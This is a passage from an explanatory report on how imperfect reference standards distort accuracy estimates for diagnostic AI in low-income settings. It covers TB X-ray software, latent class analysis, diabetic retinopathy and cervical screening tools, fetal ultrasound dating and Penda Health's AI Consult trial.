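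Some apparent false alarms are the software's mistakes rather than errors in the reference test. Das, Vongpromek and colleagues (2022), in *Field evaluation of the diagnostic performance of EasyScan GO*, compared another AI microscope with expert microscopists in 11 countries and found a sensitivity of 91% and a specificity of 76%. Specificity was 85% at sites that prepared good slides and only 52% at the others, which suggests that the software was mistaking dirt and stain for parasites. Infections that the microscopists missed might still explain some of the false alarms.

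PCR isn't always the right standard either. Where malaria is common, many people carry a few parasites without feeling ill, so a feverish patient with a positive PCR result may be sick from something else. PCR is a good standard for infection, but a poorer one for whether malaria is causing the fever. Lewis and Torgerson (2012), in *A tutorial in estimating the prevalence of disease in humans and animals*, advise evaluators to define what counts as diseased before any analysis, because otherwise the results have no biological meaning.

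### Barely positive for tuberculosis

The lowest positive result on Xpert Ultra, a newer and more sensitive version of Xpert, is called "trace". It means the test found a tiny amount of the bacterium's DNA, which could come from early TB or from dead bacteria left by an old infection.

Visek, Dalmat and colleagues (2026), in *Prevalence and Predictors of Tuberculosis in Adults and Adolescents*, enrolled 311 patients in Uganda and South Africa with trace results on an Ultra test. Each had an X-ray, a second Ultra test, two cultures and a clinical examination. Patients who remained untreated returned for more tests after one and three months. The share counted as having TB depended on how TB was defined.

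| What counts as TB | Patients with TB | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Positive culture at enrolment | 61 of 311 | 20% |
| Positive culture within three months | 68 of 227 | 30% |
| Positive culture, or a repeat Ultra result above trace, within three months | 99 of 240 | 41% |
| Positive culture, a clinician's recommendation to treat, or death from TB, within three months | 145 of 301 | 48% |

The totals differ partly because some patients started treatment before any culture had confirmed TB. Treatment kills the bacteria, so a later negative culture would be weak evidence about what the patient had at the start. The 30% figure excludes 72 such patients and 12 others who had no three-month culture result. Counting all 84 as healthy lowers it to 22%.

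None of the four definitions is clearly right. Culture can miss people with few bacteria, while clinicians may treat people who don't have TB. Of the 99 patients in the third row, 31 had a positive Ultra result but no positive culture, and clinicians judged 16 of those 31 Ultra results to be false positives.

Software that reads X-rays does poorly on these patients. *Accuracy of computer-aided detection of chest x-rays for pulmonary tuberculosis among adults* (Sung, Nalutaaya and colleagues, 2026) evaluated one such product, qXR, on X-rays from 276 adults with trace results in the same two countries. The area under the curve was 0.65, where 0.5 is no better than chance. At the maker's threshold, sensitivity was 66% and specificity was 54%. Breuninger and colleagues measured an area of 0.84 for a different product in Tanzania, but they excluded patients whose condition was unclear.

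### Combining tests

The last two rows of the table are composite reference standards, rules that combine several pieces of evidence into one verdict. A composite can catch cases that any single test would miss, but the result can depend largely on which rule the evaluator chooses.

MacLean, Kohli and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian latent class analysis produced diagnostic accuracy estimates that were more interpretable*, re-analysed data from a New Delhi hospital on 230 patients with suspected TB meningitis, an infection of the membranes around the brain. An earlier study of the same patients had compared Xpert with four composite reference standards, which required one, two, three or four positive findings. Xpert's sensitivity was 33%, 50%, 70% and 100% respectively. It rose because the stricter standards counted only the patients with the clearest disease, whom Xpert rarely misses.

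MacLean and colleagues estimated the accuracy of the composite reference standards. Counting anyone with at least one positive test as having meningitis caught 95% of cases but wrongly included 12% of people without the disease. Requiring four positive tests wrongly included nobody but caught only 18% of cases.

A composite can also favour a tool by including the same kind of evidence the tool uses. South Africa's national TB survey counted some people with positive Ultra results as cases only if their X-rays also suggested TB. By that standard, 98% of people with TB had an abnormal X-ray. *Evaluation of tuberculosis diagnostic test accuracy using Bayesian latent class analysis* (Keter, Lynen and colleagues, 2023) put the figure at about 84% in a rural district, using a method that did not require an abnormal X-ray. The survey's definition would have given the same advantage to any X-ray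 software graded against it. In the trace study, clinicians could see the X-rays when they decided whom to treat, so their recommendations are not an independent check on X-ray software either.

### Waiting for the disease to show itself

Follow-up can serve as the reference standard when tests at the first visit leave doubt. In the trace study, 25 of the 145 diagnoses under the broadest definition came from evidence gathered after the first visit.

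Three months of follow-up may be too short for a disease as slow as TB. In *Long-term risk of tuberculosis among individuals with Xpert Ultra trace screening results*, Sung, Nantale and colleagues (2026) followed people in Kampala whose trace results came from a screening programme rather than a clinic visit. According to *Current and Emerging Diagnostic Approaches for Tuberculosis in People Living with HIV*, 14% had a positive culture at the start. Among those not treated, the cumulative risk of TB was 24% after one year and 33% after two, compared with 3% after two years among people whose Ultra test had been negative.

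Longer follow-up detects more slow-progressing cases, but it also includes people who became ill after the original test. If someone develops TB 20 months after an X-ray, the software that cleared the image may have been right at the time. The 3% risk in the comparison group suggests that new infections explain few of the later cases, but it doesn't distinguish people who already had the disease from those whose old infection later became active.

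Detailed scans can help with this question, but few programmes could afford them. *PET–CT benchmarked detection and 5-year progression of asymptomatic tuberculosis* describes 18 people who had no symptoms at the start and were diagnosed with TB over the next five years. Their initial scans had shown signs of active or inactive TB in 14 of them.

Waiting also leaves people who may have TB untreated. Two of the 311 patients in the trace study died within three months, one of them from TB. Patients too ill to wait start treatment, so follow-up mostly settles the diagnosis in milder cases.

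### Estimating accuracy without knowing who is sick

An evaluator who knows the reference's error rates can correct for them with algebra. In the clinic example, the reference was positive for 9.8% of people. Subtracting its 2% false-alarm rate leaves 7.8%, and dividing by 78% (its 80% sensitivity minus that 2%) gives the true prevalence of 10%. But this works only if the error rates were measured in a similar population.

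Latent class analysis tries to estimate how many people are sick and how accurate each test is, when who is sick is hidden, or "latent". It looks for the values that best explain how often the tests agree and disagree. The results below are for the tool and the imperfect reference when their mistakes are independent, with 1,000 people in each place.

| Tool | Reference | Clinic (100 sick) | Village (10 sick) |
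|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | Positive | 74 | 9 |
| Positive | Negative | 106 | 99 |
| Negative | Positive | 24 | 19 |
| Negative | Negative | 796 | 873 |

An evaluator who has only the clinic's results can't work out what produced them. The reference could be perfect, with 98 people sick and the tool 75% sensitive. Or the tool could be perfect, with 180 people sick and the reference 41% sensitive. Both explanations fit the clinic's four numbers exactly, as does the true explanation.

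This is because the clinic's four numbers must add up to 1,000, so they contain only three independent pieces of information, while there are five unknowns: the prevalence, and the sensitivity and specificity of each of the two tests.

Adding the village provides three more pieces of information and only one more unknown, its prevalence. There are now six of each, so the problem can be solved, as the statisticians Hui and Walter showed in 1980. This rules out the false explanations. If the reference were perfect, the tool's sensitivity would have to be 75% at the clinic and about 33% in the village. If the tool were perfect, the reference's sensitivity would have to fall from 41% at the clinic to under 10% in the village. Using three tests in one population also works, because it provides seven pieces of information for seven unknowns.

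*Comparison of Two Rift Valley Fever Serological Tests in Cameroonian Cattle Populations* sets out the assumptions of the Hui and Walter method. Prevalence must differ between the populations, since otherwise the second adds no new information, and each test must be equally accurate in both. These two requirements are hard to meet together for X-ray software. A clinic and a village differ in prevalence, but accuracy probably differs between them too, because clinic patients tend to be sicker.

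The method also assumes conditional independence, which means that among people who are all sick, or all healthy, the result of one test gives no clue to the result of the other. For sick people:

P(both tests positive | sick) = Se₁ × Se₂

Se₁ and Se₂ are the sensitivities of the two tests. If these are 90% and 80% and the tests' errors are independent, both tests should be positive in 72 of 100 sick people and both negative in 2. But if both tests depend on the same sign of disease, such as the number of bacteria, they will tend to miss the same patients. In the earlier example, where the reference missed everyone the tool missed, both tests were positive in 80 sick people and both were negative in 10.

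The Hui and Walter method, applied to the clinic and village in that example, gives a sensitivity of 100% for the tool and 90% for the reference, when the true figures are 90% and 80%. It also gives 89 sick people at the clinic instead of 100, because it counts as healthy the people both tests missed. This wrong solution reproduces the data exactly, so checking the model's fit would not reveal the error.

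A model can allow for dependence by adding a term called a covariance:

P(both tests positive | sick) = Se₁ × Se₂ + cov

In this example, the covariance is 0.80 − 0.72 = 0.08. But each covariance is another unknown, and results from two tests in two populations are not enough to estimate it. The evaluator needs more tests, more populations or outside knowledge of how accurate the tests are.

### Latent class analysis in rural South Africa

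Keter and colleagues applied the method to 4,976 people in a screening programme in KwaZulu-Natal. They had six results for each person: reported symptoms, a radiologist's reading, scores from two versions of CAD4TB, an Ultra test and a culture. Seventy-five people (1.5%) tested positive on Ultra or culture.

When the researchers assumed that all six tests were independent, the model estimated that 18.6% of people had TB. Culture appeared to detect only 11.5% of cases, while version 6 of CAD4TB appeared to have a sensitivity of 88% and a specificity of 98%.

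The likely cause is that three of the six results came from the same X-ray. Old scars or pneumonia could make the radiologist and both versions of the software positive in someone without TB. Because the model assumed that the tests' errors were independent, it could fit so much agreement only by classifying these people as having TB, so it was largely estimating how many people had abnormal lungs.

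Allowing for dependence among people with TB did not help; it raised the estimate to 20.5%. Also allowing for dependence among people without TB lowered it to 1.1%, and after adjustment for age, sex and HIV status it was 0.9%.

| | All tests independent | Dependence allowed, adjusted for age, sex and HIV |
|---|---|---|
| People with TB | 18.6% | 0.9% |
| CAD4TB version 6: sensitivity | 88.2% | 81.1% |
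| CAD4TB version 6: specificity | 98.4% | 82.5% |
| Ultra: sensitivity | 11.7% | 62.2% |
| Culture: sensitivity | 11.5% | 75.9% |

The right-hand column is far more believable, but its figures are estimates from a model. The programme took sputum only from people with symptoms or an abnormal X-ray, so the data leave out anyone with TB who had neither, and the software's true sensitivity is probably lower. The researchers also gave the model starting assumptions from earlier work, including that culture detects about 80% of the TB cases that Ultra misses, so the estimate for culture depends partly on those assumptions.

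### What critics say

The main criticism of latent class analysis is that nobody can check its estimates against the data, because the data don't show who was sick. In the South African study, for example, one model put prevalence at 20.5% and another put it at 1.1%, but their scores on one standard measure of how badly a model fits were almost the same, at 5,025 and 5,017 respectively. Another measure separated them more clearly, at 86 and 68.

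Lewis and Torgerson recommend the method but note that few studies have compared its results with the truth. In one that did, with three imperfect tests on 666 samples, the model estimated a prevalence of 42% against a true figure of 54%, and it overestimated the tests' accuracy. In their worked example, the estimated prevalence was 36% with one covariance term and 18% without it. They advise fitting several versions with different dependence assumptions and comparing them. They also warn that the Hui and Walter approach can perform very poorly when the populations have similar prevalences.

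MacLean and colleagues acknowledge that the method has been criticised as a "black box" and that a badly specified model is hard to detect. They still prefer it to composites because it uses every test result and gives one estimate with a margin of error. For Xpert in TB meningitis, that estimate was 53% (range 36% to 73%). They tried to validate their model by checking whether patients with a higher estimated probability of TB were more likely to have been treated. The check was of little use because clinicians treated almost everyone with any positive test. Of 27 patients whose only positive result was a non-specific marker of inflammation, 26 got TB drugs, though their estimated probability of TB meningitis was 33%.

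Keter and colleagues could tell that the model's estimate that 18.6% of people had TB was wrong because culture had found it in only about 1% of the same people. They could not have told this from the model's margin of error, which was 17.4% to 19.8%. For a disease with no test as good as culture, an evaluator might have accepted the estimate and concluded that the software was nearly perfect at recognising healthy people.

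## Image tools checked by specialist graders

Diabetic retinopathy is damage that diabetes does to small blood vessels in the retina, at the back of the eye. No blood or sputum test can detect it, so a specialist examines the retina or a photograph of it and assigns one of five grades: none, mild, moderate, severe or proliferative. Proliferative retinopathy often leads to blindness if untreated. Specialists also look for macular oedema, a swelling at the centre of the retina. Screening programmes usually refer anyone with oedema, or with moderate or worse retinopathy, to an eye doctor.

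Several companies sell software that grades retinal photographs, and countries with few eye doctors have good reason to want it. Thailand, for example, has about 200 retinal specialists for 4.5 million people with diabetes. Evaluators compare the software's grades with those of specialists who read the same photographs, so its measured accuracy depends on who the specialists were, how they settled disagreements and how they handled unreadable photographs.

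### How graders settle disagreements

A single specialist is a weak reference standard. In *Performance of a Deep-Learning Algorithm vs Manual Grading for Detecting Diabetic Retinopathy*, Rajan, Wu and colleagues (2019) tested Google's software on 3,049 patients at two Indian eye hospitals and had a trained grader and a retina specialist at each hospital read the photographs. The four readers each caught between 73% and 90% of the cases of moderate or worse retinopathy. The weakest of them would have been a poor reference, like the weaker malaria microscopist in Ghana.

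A majority vote among several readers is better than one reader's grade, but it can still miss many cases. Zhelev, Peters and colleagues (2023), in *Test accuracy of artificial intelligence-based grading of fundus images in diabetic retinopathy*, reviewed 43 studies, including an American one in which three retina specialists discussed each photograph until they agreed. Three general ophthalmologists, working alone, each caught 75% to 76% of the cases that this panel identified, and their majority vote caught 84%. Some of the remaining gap is probably due to the panel's greater expertise rather than the discussion.

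Panels are expensive, so many studies convene one only when the software and a human grader disagree. These studies then count any case that both miss as healthy, the same flaw as in the Henan X-ray study.

*Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity* (Ruamviboonsuk, Krause and colleagues, 2019) measured how much sensitivity estimates depend on which photographs specialists check. The researchers ran Google's software on photographs from Thailand's national screening programme that regional graders had already read, then sent a specialist panel mainly the photographs on which the software and the graders disagreed. By that standard, the software's sensitivity was 96.8% and the graders' was 73.4%. The panel also checked a random 5% of the photographs on which the software and the graders had agreed, and overturned 3.8% of those shared readings. When the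 researchers extrapolated this to all the agreed photographs, the software's sensitivity fell to 86.2% and the graders' to 61.1%.

A correction of 3.8% can lower sensitivity by ten points because healthy eyes greatly outnumber diseased ones. Suppose a panel confirms disease in 1,000 of 10,000 photographs, of which the software flagged 968. The software and the grader both cleared 8,500 others. If 1.5% of those show disease, the software missed another 128 cases, and its sensitivity falls from 97% to 86% (968 of 1,128). The Thai software still outperformed the graders, but a health ministry that expected it to miss three cases in 100 would have greatly underestimated the number of missed cases.

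The prospective studies, which enrolled patients and then tested the software on them, used quite different standards.

| Study | What counted as disease | Who set the reference | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| India, Aravind Eye Hospital | Moderate or worse retinopathy | Three retina specialists, by consensus on every patient | 88.9% | 92.2% |
| India, Sankara Nethralaya | Moderate or worse retinopathy | The same panel, on disagreements only | 92.1% | 95.2% |
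| Thailand, nine primary care sites | Severe or proliferative retinopathy, or oedema | Three US retina specialists, on a sample of images | 91.4% | 95.4% |
| Zambia, 3,093 eyes | Moderate or worse retinopathy, oedema or an unreadable image | Two senior graders, with no reported way of settling disputes | 92.3% | 89.0% |

The Indian hospital that used the cheaper procedure reported the higher sensitivity, as the flaw would lead us to expect, although the two hospitals also had different patients. Zhelev and colleagues rated the Zambian study's reference standard at high risk of bias. That study tested software from Singapore, which its developers had trained on 76,370 photographs, according to Seminara's *Using AI to Screen for Diabetic Retinopathy in Africa*.

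The Thai study is the closest of the three to routine care. In *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning*, Ruamviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues (2022) gave 7,651 patients the software's result during the visit, and Thai retina specialists re-read every image as a safeguard. The specialists' sensitivity was 84.8%, lower than the software's. In *Artificial intelligence deployment in diabetic retinopathy*, Yuan and Lee (2022) point out that the national programme's usual graders are not retina specialists, so the study doesn't show how software paired with those graders would perform.

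### Photographs nobody can read

A photograph may be too dark or blurred to grade, or a cataract may block the view. For *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (2020), Beede, Baylor and colleagues watched nurses use Google's software in 11 Thai clinics. The software rejected more than a fifth of the images, according to the MIT Technology Review article *Google's medical AI was super accurate in a lab*. Nurses were photographing dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light. When the software rejected a patient's images, they had to tell the patient to see a specialist elsewhere on another day.

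An evaluator has to decide how to count patients whose images the software can't read. Suppose a programme photographs 1,000 people, of whom 100 have disease that needs treatment. The software can't read the images of 200 people, and 30 of them have the disease. That is a larger share than among the rest, because older people more often have both the disease and unreadable images. Among the 800 people with readable images, the software flags 66 of the 70 with disease and clears 694 of the 730 without it.

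| What happens to the 200 | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| The evaluator leaves them out | 66 of 70 (94%) | 694 of 730 (95%) |
| The clinic refers them all | 96 of 100 (96%) | 694 of 900 (77%) |
| The clinic sends them home | 66 of 100 (66%) | 864 of 900 (96%) |

Leaving out the 200 produces sensitivity and specificity figures that no real clinic could achieve together. A clinic has to do something with the 200, and its choice will lower either specificity by 18 points or sensitivity by 28 points.

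Even the referral row is optimistic, because it assumes that referred patients go. In *Real-World Evaluation of AI-Driven Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Public Health Settings*, Duggal, Chauhan and colleagues (2025) followed up 64 people referred by a community health centre in Punjab. They could confirm that nine had gone, five of them to places with no eye service.

Studies often leave out unreadable images. The 2019 Thai study dropped 4,595 of its 29,943 photographs because the grader, the software or both had found them unreadable, and its researchers acknowledge that this may have inflated the results. In a study on the Caribbean island of Dominica, *Real-world evaluation of smartphone-based artificial intelligence to screen for diabetic retinopathy*, the software graded every image, but the analysis left out patients if the human grader could read neither eye. *Diagnostic test accuracy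 of artificial intelligence in screening for referable diabetic retinopathy*, a meta-analysis, excluded unreadable images on the grounds that including them would make the software's performance hard to interpret. That is reasonable for measuring how well the software recognises disease in clear pictures, but a clinic manager needs to know what happens to every patient photographed, including those whose images are unreadable.

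The Zambian researchers instead counted an unreadable image as a reason for referral. This keeps everyone in the analysis, but part of the software's 92.3% sensitivity then comes from recognising bad photographs. Its sensitivity for sight-threatening disease alone was 99.4%.

Whether an image is readable is a matter of judgement. *The diagnostic accuracy of diabetes retinopathy screening by ophthalmic clinical officers* reports that in two Kenyan county hospitals, three levels of grader each examined about 600 eye images and judged 89.4%, 80.5% and 82.8% of them readable. Whoever judges readability also decides which patients count towards the software's score.

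Software can also grade images that it should reject. In the Punjab study, it rated 682 of 686 eyes readable, while the human graders could not read 50, 21 of which had cataracts. The software rejected only four of those 50 and graded the other 46. Its reported sensitivity of 78.9% for disease needing referral appears to cover only the eyes that the graders could read. If the software called some of the 46 healthy, those patients were falsely reassured, and the published figure does not reflect this.

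### Grading a sample of routine images

A running programme can send a small random sample of its images to a panel to estimate errors across the whole programme. Brant, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India*, did this for Google's software after it had screened about 600,000 people in Tamil Nadu. They drew images at random roughly once a quarter from 2019 to 2023, one per patient. Three American ophthalmologists graded each image, and the analysis kept only the 4,537 on which all three reached a consensus. This excluded the most debatable images, which are probably also the ones the software gets wrong most often.

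The graders found severe or proliferative retinopathy in 146 images. The software graded four of these as moderate, but moderate disease also leads to referral, so it would have sent all 146 patients to an eye doctor. The published sensitivity is 97.0%.

That percentage matches 129 of 133, not 142 of 146. The calculation leaves out 13 images that the software apparently found unreadable. Sensitivity is 129 of 146, or 88%, if those images count as missed severe cases, and 100% if they count as caught because the programme refers patients with unreadable images. The 100% figure is the most relevant of the three to patient safety, but it depends on a policy that produces many referrals. The software could not read 947 of the 4,537 images and graded 674 as moderate or worse, so unreadable images led to more referrals than visible retinopathy did. Among people over 60, nearly a third of the images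 were unreadable.

Brant and colleagues apply the sample's 3.7% rate of severe disease to all 600,000 people and estimate that the programme has referred at least 22,200 severe cases. The claim that it missed none is much less certain because it is based on 146 images. By the rule used earlier for tuberculosis samples, zero misses in 146 is compatible with a true miss rate of about 2%, or about 450 missed people. The next table shows how easily a sample of this size can contain no missed cases.

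| True share of severe cases sent home | Missed cases expected among the 146 | Chance that the sample contains none | Missed cases among 22,200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0.7 | 48% | 111 |
| 1% | 1.5 | 23% | 222 |
| 2% | 2.9 | 5% | 444 |
| 3% | 4.4 | 1% | 666 |

The audit is good evidence that the software sent home fewer than 3% of severe cases, but it can't show whether the miss rate was zero or 0.5%.

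It is also slow to detect a sudden change. Each quarterly round of around 400 images contains about 13 severe cases. If a software update or a new camera caused the programme to send home one severe case in ten, a round would still have about a one-in-four chance of containing no missed cases.

A programme can learn more from the same number of gradings by mostly checking the people it sent home, since those it referred should see a specialist anyway. A Chinese team did something close to this in *Screening Referable Diabetic Retinopathy Using a Semi-automated Deep Learning Algorithm Assisted Approach*. Its software graded 32,378 images and flagged 480. Human graders then checked all 480, another 624 images from the same patients, and a random 1,500 of the remaining 31,274. They confirmed disease in 191 of the flagged images and found it in seven images that the software had missed.

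The effect of those seven missed images on estimated sensitivity depends on which group they came from. The graders looked at all 624 images from flagged patients, so each missed image in that group counts once, while each of the 1,500 randomly sampled images represents about 21 images. If all seven were among the 624, the software caught 191 of 198 diseased images, or 96%. If all seven were in the random sample, they represent about 146 missed images, and sensitivity was 57%. The consequences for patients also differ, because a patient whose other eye the software had flagged would have been referred anyway. An audit that doesn't report which group each missed case came from is close to useless for estimating sensitivity.

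As with chest X-rays, this kind of audit can't find disease that the image doesn't show. The cameras in Tamil Nadu captured a 45-degree view, which can miss damage at the edge of the retina. The graders also had to infer oedema from fatty deposits because the clinics had no scanner to measure the swelling.

### When the graders disagree with the tissue

In cervical screening, unlike eye screening, a laboratory can check the result by examining a tissue sample under a microscope. In many poor countries, health workers usually screen by dabbing the cervix with dilute acetic acid and looking for patches that turn white. Healthy tissue can also turn white, so workers often disagree.

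In 2019 a team led by the US National Cancer Institute reported that software detected cervical precancer and cancer from photographs much more accurately than specialists did. The team used images of more than 9,000 women in Costa Rica and judged the software by whether each woman had or later developed precancer or cancer, confirmed mostly from tissue. The area under the curve was 0.91 for the software and 0.69 for the specialists who had originally read the same images, which shows that specialists' readings can differ widely from tissue results. Software trained and graded on those readings would have learned to repeat the specialists' mistakes.

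Using tissue results avoided that problem, but the 0.91 did not hold up either. In 2024 members of the team wrote that later studies had failed to confirm reports of outstanding accuracy, including their own early work. One difficulty was the borderline cases. Many images fall between clearly normal and clearly precancerous, and forcing each into one of two groups teaches the software a distinction that isn't there. *Reproducible and clinically translatable deep neural networks for cancer screening* (2023) describes a rebuilt version, developed from 17,013 images of 9,462 women. The researchers added a "gray zone" category for ambiguous cases and took steps against overfitting, in which software learns quirks of its training images that don't carry over to new ones. They also chose among designs partly by whether the software gave the same answer for repeat images of the same woman. That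 test doesn't require knowing the correct diagnosis, because if two photographs taken minutes apart get different results, at least one result is wrong.

A new camera also caused trouble in Zambia, where clinics took the images with a Samsung J8 smartphone. The software had not been trained on pictures from this phone, so the researchers retrained it on local images, adding them in steps, as *Validation in Zambia of a cervical screening strategy* describes. They judged images from 40 women in each of the three categories enough for reasonable performance. This is encouraging for other programmes, but those 120 women needed reliable diagnoses first. *Internal validation of Automated Visual Evaluation (AVE) on smartphone images* (Hu, Mwanahamuntu and colleagues, 2024) also describes work in Zambia. An internal validation tests software on the same kind of data that the developers used to build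 it, so the results don't show whether the software would work with another phone in another country.

Tissue is not a perfect standard either. Clinicians usually take it from the spot that looks most suspicious and rarely take any from a woman whose cervix looks normal, so verification is again partial.

### Fixing the answer in advance

For a few questions, an evaluator can establish the right answer before anyone uses the software. The best example is the age of a pregnancy. Clinicians need it to tell whether a baby is premature or growing too slowly, but many women in low-income countries first visit a clinic when the age is already hard to estimate.

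Early in pregnancy, embryos of the same age are nearly the same length, so a skilled sonographer can measure one by ultrasound and date the pregnancy to within a few days. The evaluator can then calculate how far along the woman is at any later visit by adding the days since that scan. A woman who was nine weeks pregnant at the scan and returns 70 days later is 19 weeks pregnant, even if a later scan suggests otherwise.

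Stringer and colleagues used this design in Lusaka, Zambia, and Chapel Hill, North Carolina, in a 2024 *JAMA* study. Sonographers dated 400 pregnancies in the first trimester. At later visits, people with no ultrasound training moved a low-cost, battery-powered probe across each woman's abdomen in set sweeps, and software estimated the pregnancy's age from the recording. A professional sonographer then measured the fetus on an expensive machine. Between 14 and 27 weeks, the software was wrong by 3.2 days on average and the sonographers by 3.0 days. The software's estimates were within a week of the true age 91% of the time, and the sonographers' estimates 92% of the time.

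Using the sonographer's measurement at the later visit as the reference could have misled the evaluators. If a fetus is 20 weeks old but small for its age, the sonographer and the software might both estimate 19 weeks from its size. The software would then appear to be exactly right, but compared with the age fixed by a scan ten weeks earlier, both estimates are a week too low. The early scan works as a standard because its errors have little to do with how the fetus grew afterwards.

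This design can include only women who come to a clinic in the first trimester, and in many places most do not. Those who come later may be poorer or less well nourished, with smaller babies, and the software would be most useful to them. Stringer and colleagues also enrolled only single pregnancies with no detected abnormality, so their figures do not cover twins.

The approach also requires an answer that stays true or changes on a known schedule. Sickle-cell disease is inherited, so a newborn's blood test for it is still correct when the child is ten and could serve as the reference for a tool used years later. But an early pregnancy scan can't establish whether the baby will be head-down at 36 weeks, because babies turn. Last year's retinal photograph does not show whether retinopathy has worsened since, and no one can decide beforehand how urgently a feverish child will need a doctor.

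## Physicians judging real visits

Much of the work of a primary care clinic leaves no image or sample to check again. For example, a mother says her child has vomited four times, and a clinical officer examines the child and decides on a diagnosis and treatment. To judge such a decision, evaluators usually ask physicians to read the record of the visit. Penda Health, a Nairobi clinic network, has evaluated its language-model tool, AI Consult, largely this way.

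### How AI Consult works

Penda introduced the first version in February 2024. The officer clicked a button in the electronic record, chose a type of feedback and received advice that could run to several paragraphs. Officers often didn't use it, and when they did, they often left their notes unchanged.

The second version, from January 2025, runs automatically each time the officer finishes typing in a key field, such as the diagnosis or the prescription. The software sends the record so far, without the patient's name, to OpenAI's GPT-4o model, along with instructions that include a summary of clinical guidelines and examples of serious and trivial problems. The model returns a colour, a reason and a suggestion. Green means no concern, yellow shows a bell that the officer can open or ignore, and red opens a pop-up that the officer must acknowledge before going on. The officer can still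 keep the original plan.

In one visit, an officer diagnosed a vomiting two-year-old with tonsillitis but did not mention the anaemia shown by the child's blood test. After a red alert flagged the omission, the officer added iron deficiency anaemia to the diagnosis.

### Rating 5,666 visits

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) reports a study in which Penda gave the second version to a randomly chosen half of its clinicians. The study ran in 15 clinics from 30 January to 18 April 2025, with 57 clinicians who had the tool and 49 who did not. The paper gives a total of 39,849 visits, but its two groups add up to 39,579. Two digits were probably swapped, because OpenAI's *Pioneering an AI clinical copilot with Penda Health* (2025) lists 20,859 visits with AI where the paper lists 20,589.

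The researchers drew 5,666 visits at random and sent the written records to 108 physicians, 29 of them from Kenya. The physicians scored four parts of each visit from 1 to 5, and a score of 1 or 2 counted as an error. For example, an antibiotic with no recorded reason scored 1 for treatment. The table shows the results for the last seven weeks, with approximate error rates worked out from the published reductions.

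| | Errors without AI | Errors with AI | Relative reduction | Kappa between two physicians |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| History and examination | 28% | 19% | 32% | 0.26 |
| Choice of tests | 35% | 31% | 10% | 0.29 |
| Diagnosis | 35% | 29% | 16% | 0.23 |
| Treatment | 57% | 49% | 13% | 0.22 |

Adjusting for differences between clinicians, clinics and patients barely changed the reductions for diagnosis and treatment, but the reduction for tests was no longer statistically significant.

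The table leaves out the first month, when the results looked much weaker. Diagnostic errors were 6% lower with AI and treatment errors 4% lower, and both differences could be due to chance. Officers were ignoring many red alerts then. Penda later fixed a fault that had made the alerts slow, appointed a champion in each clinic and told officers how they compared with their colleagues. The later result therefore reflects the software and the coaching together, and another clinic network would have to copy both to expect the same result.

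Penda also calls patients eight days after a visit to ask whether they feel better, and it reached about 38% of them. Of those, 3.8% in the AI group and 4.3% in the other group were not feeling better, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The calls can't rule out a benefit or a harm among patients who did not respond, and Korom and colleagues treat the result as exploratory.

Whether patients sought care elsewhere afterwards was a poor guide to the quality of their care. Those whose prescriptions the physicians rated inappropriate were less likely to do so (7.9%) than those whose prescriptions were rated appropriate (12.3%). Patients who go home with an unnecessary antibiotic may be more satisfied than those told to rest.

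### When two physicians read the same record

Two physicians independently rated 1,387 of the visits, which allowed the researchers to calculate kappa, the measure of agreement beyond chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two physicians review the same 100 visits and each finds a diagnostic error in 32. If they marked visits at random, both would find an error in about 10 and neither would in about 46, so they would agree on about 56. If they instead agree on 66, with both finding an error in 15 and neither in 51, kappa is (0.66 − 0.56) / (1 − 0.56), or about 0.22, close to the level in the study. When one physician finds an error, the other finds one in the same visit less than half the time.

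Korom and colleagues also report that two physicians' scores were within one point of each other in 66% to 78% of visits. Physicians can meet this standard and still disagree about whether there was an error, because a 2 counts as an error and a 3 does not.

Disagreement on this scale makes both individual verdicts and the overall error rate unreliable. It does not by itself undermine the comparison between the two groups. If physicians make the same kinds of mistakes in both groups, those mistakes make the difference look smaller and the tool look less useful than it is.

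Suppose that 30 of every 100 visits without AI contain a real error, and 20 of every 100 with AI do. Each physician catches 65% of the real errors and wrongly marks 17% of the error-free visits. The physicians then mark 31.4 visits per 100 without AI and 26.6 with it. The real reduction is a third, but the measured reduction is 15%. Two physicians this accurate would have a kappa of about 0.22.

### What the rater cannot see

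That reassurance doesn't hold if the tool changes the notes as well as the care. The physicians never met the patients, so they could judge only what the officer had typed, and AI Consult prompts officers to type more. By the end of the study, the typical note was 600 characters long with AI and 490 without.

Suppose an officer gets a red alert that the note has no chest examination. The officer might go back and listen to the patient's chest, which improves care. An officer who had already listened might just write it down, which improves only the record. Or the officer might type "chest clear" without having listened. The rater would read "chest clear" in all three cases and could not tell from the note which had happened.

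Better notes alone could produce the study's result. The first row below repeats the example above. In the second, care doesn't improve, but fuller notes make physicians less likely to mark a sound visit as wrong.

| What AI changes | Real errors per 100 visits, without and with AI | Sound visits wrongly marked, without and with AI | Visits marked as errors per 100, without and with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
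| Care only | 30 and 20 | 17% and 17% | 31.4 and 26.6 |
| Notes only | 30 and 30 | 17% and 10% | 31.4 and 26.5 |

An evaluator who has only the ratings can't tell these two situations apart. The bias could also lower the ratings, since a fuller note gives the rater more to criticise. If an alert leads an officer to record a fever, the rater may notice that the officer should have ordered a malaria test.

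The detailed results suggest that part of the benefit was fuller notes. The share of records with no examination of the relevant body part fell from 45% to 34%, and the share missing key history details fell from 69% to 59%. Problems that fuller notes are less likely to fix changed less. The main diagnosis was probably wrong in 26.5% of visits without AI and 23.2% with it, and officers missed a relevant second diagnosis in 27% of visits in both groups. Still, a three-point drop in wrong main diagnoses would matter to patients if real, and fuller notes may not explain all of it.

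Visits also took longer with AI, a median of 16.4 minutes compared with 13.0 without it. Officers could have spent the extra time on the patient, typing or both.

The physicians in Korom and colleagues' study did not know which visits had involved AI, or that the study was about AI. The researchers trained them by video call and gave them an example of every score in every category, agreed by three physicians on the research team. These steps make favouritism unlikely and should reduce disagreement, but the raters still could not know whether the officer had really listened to the chest.

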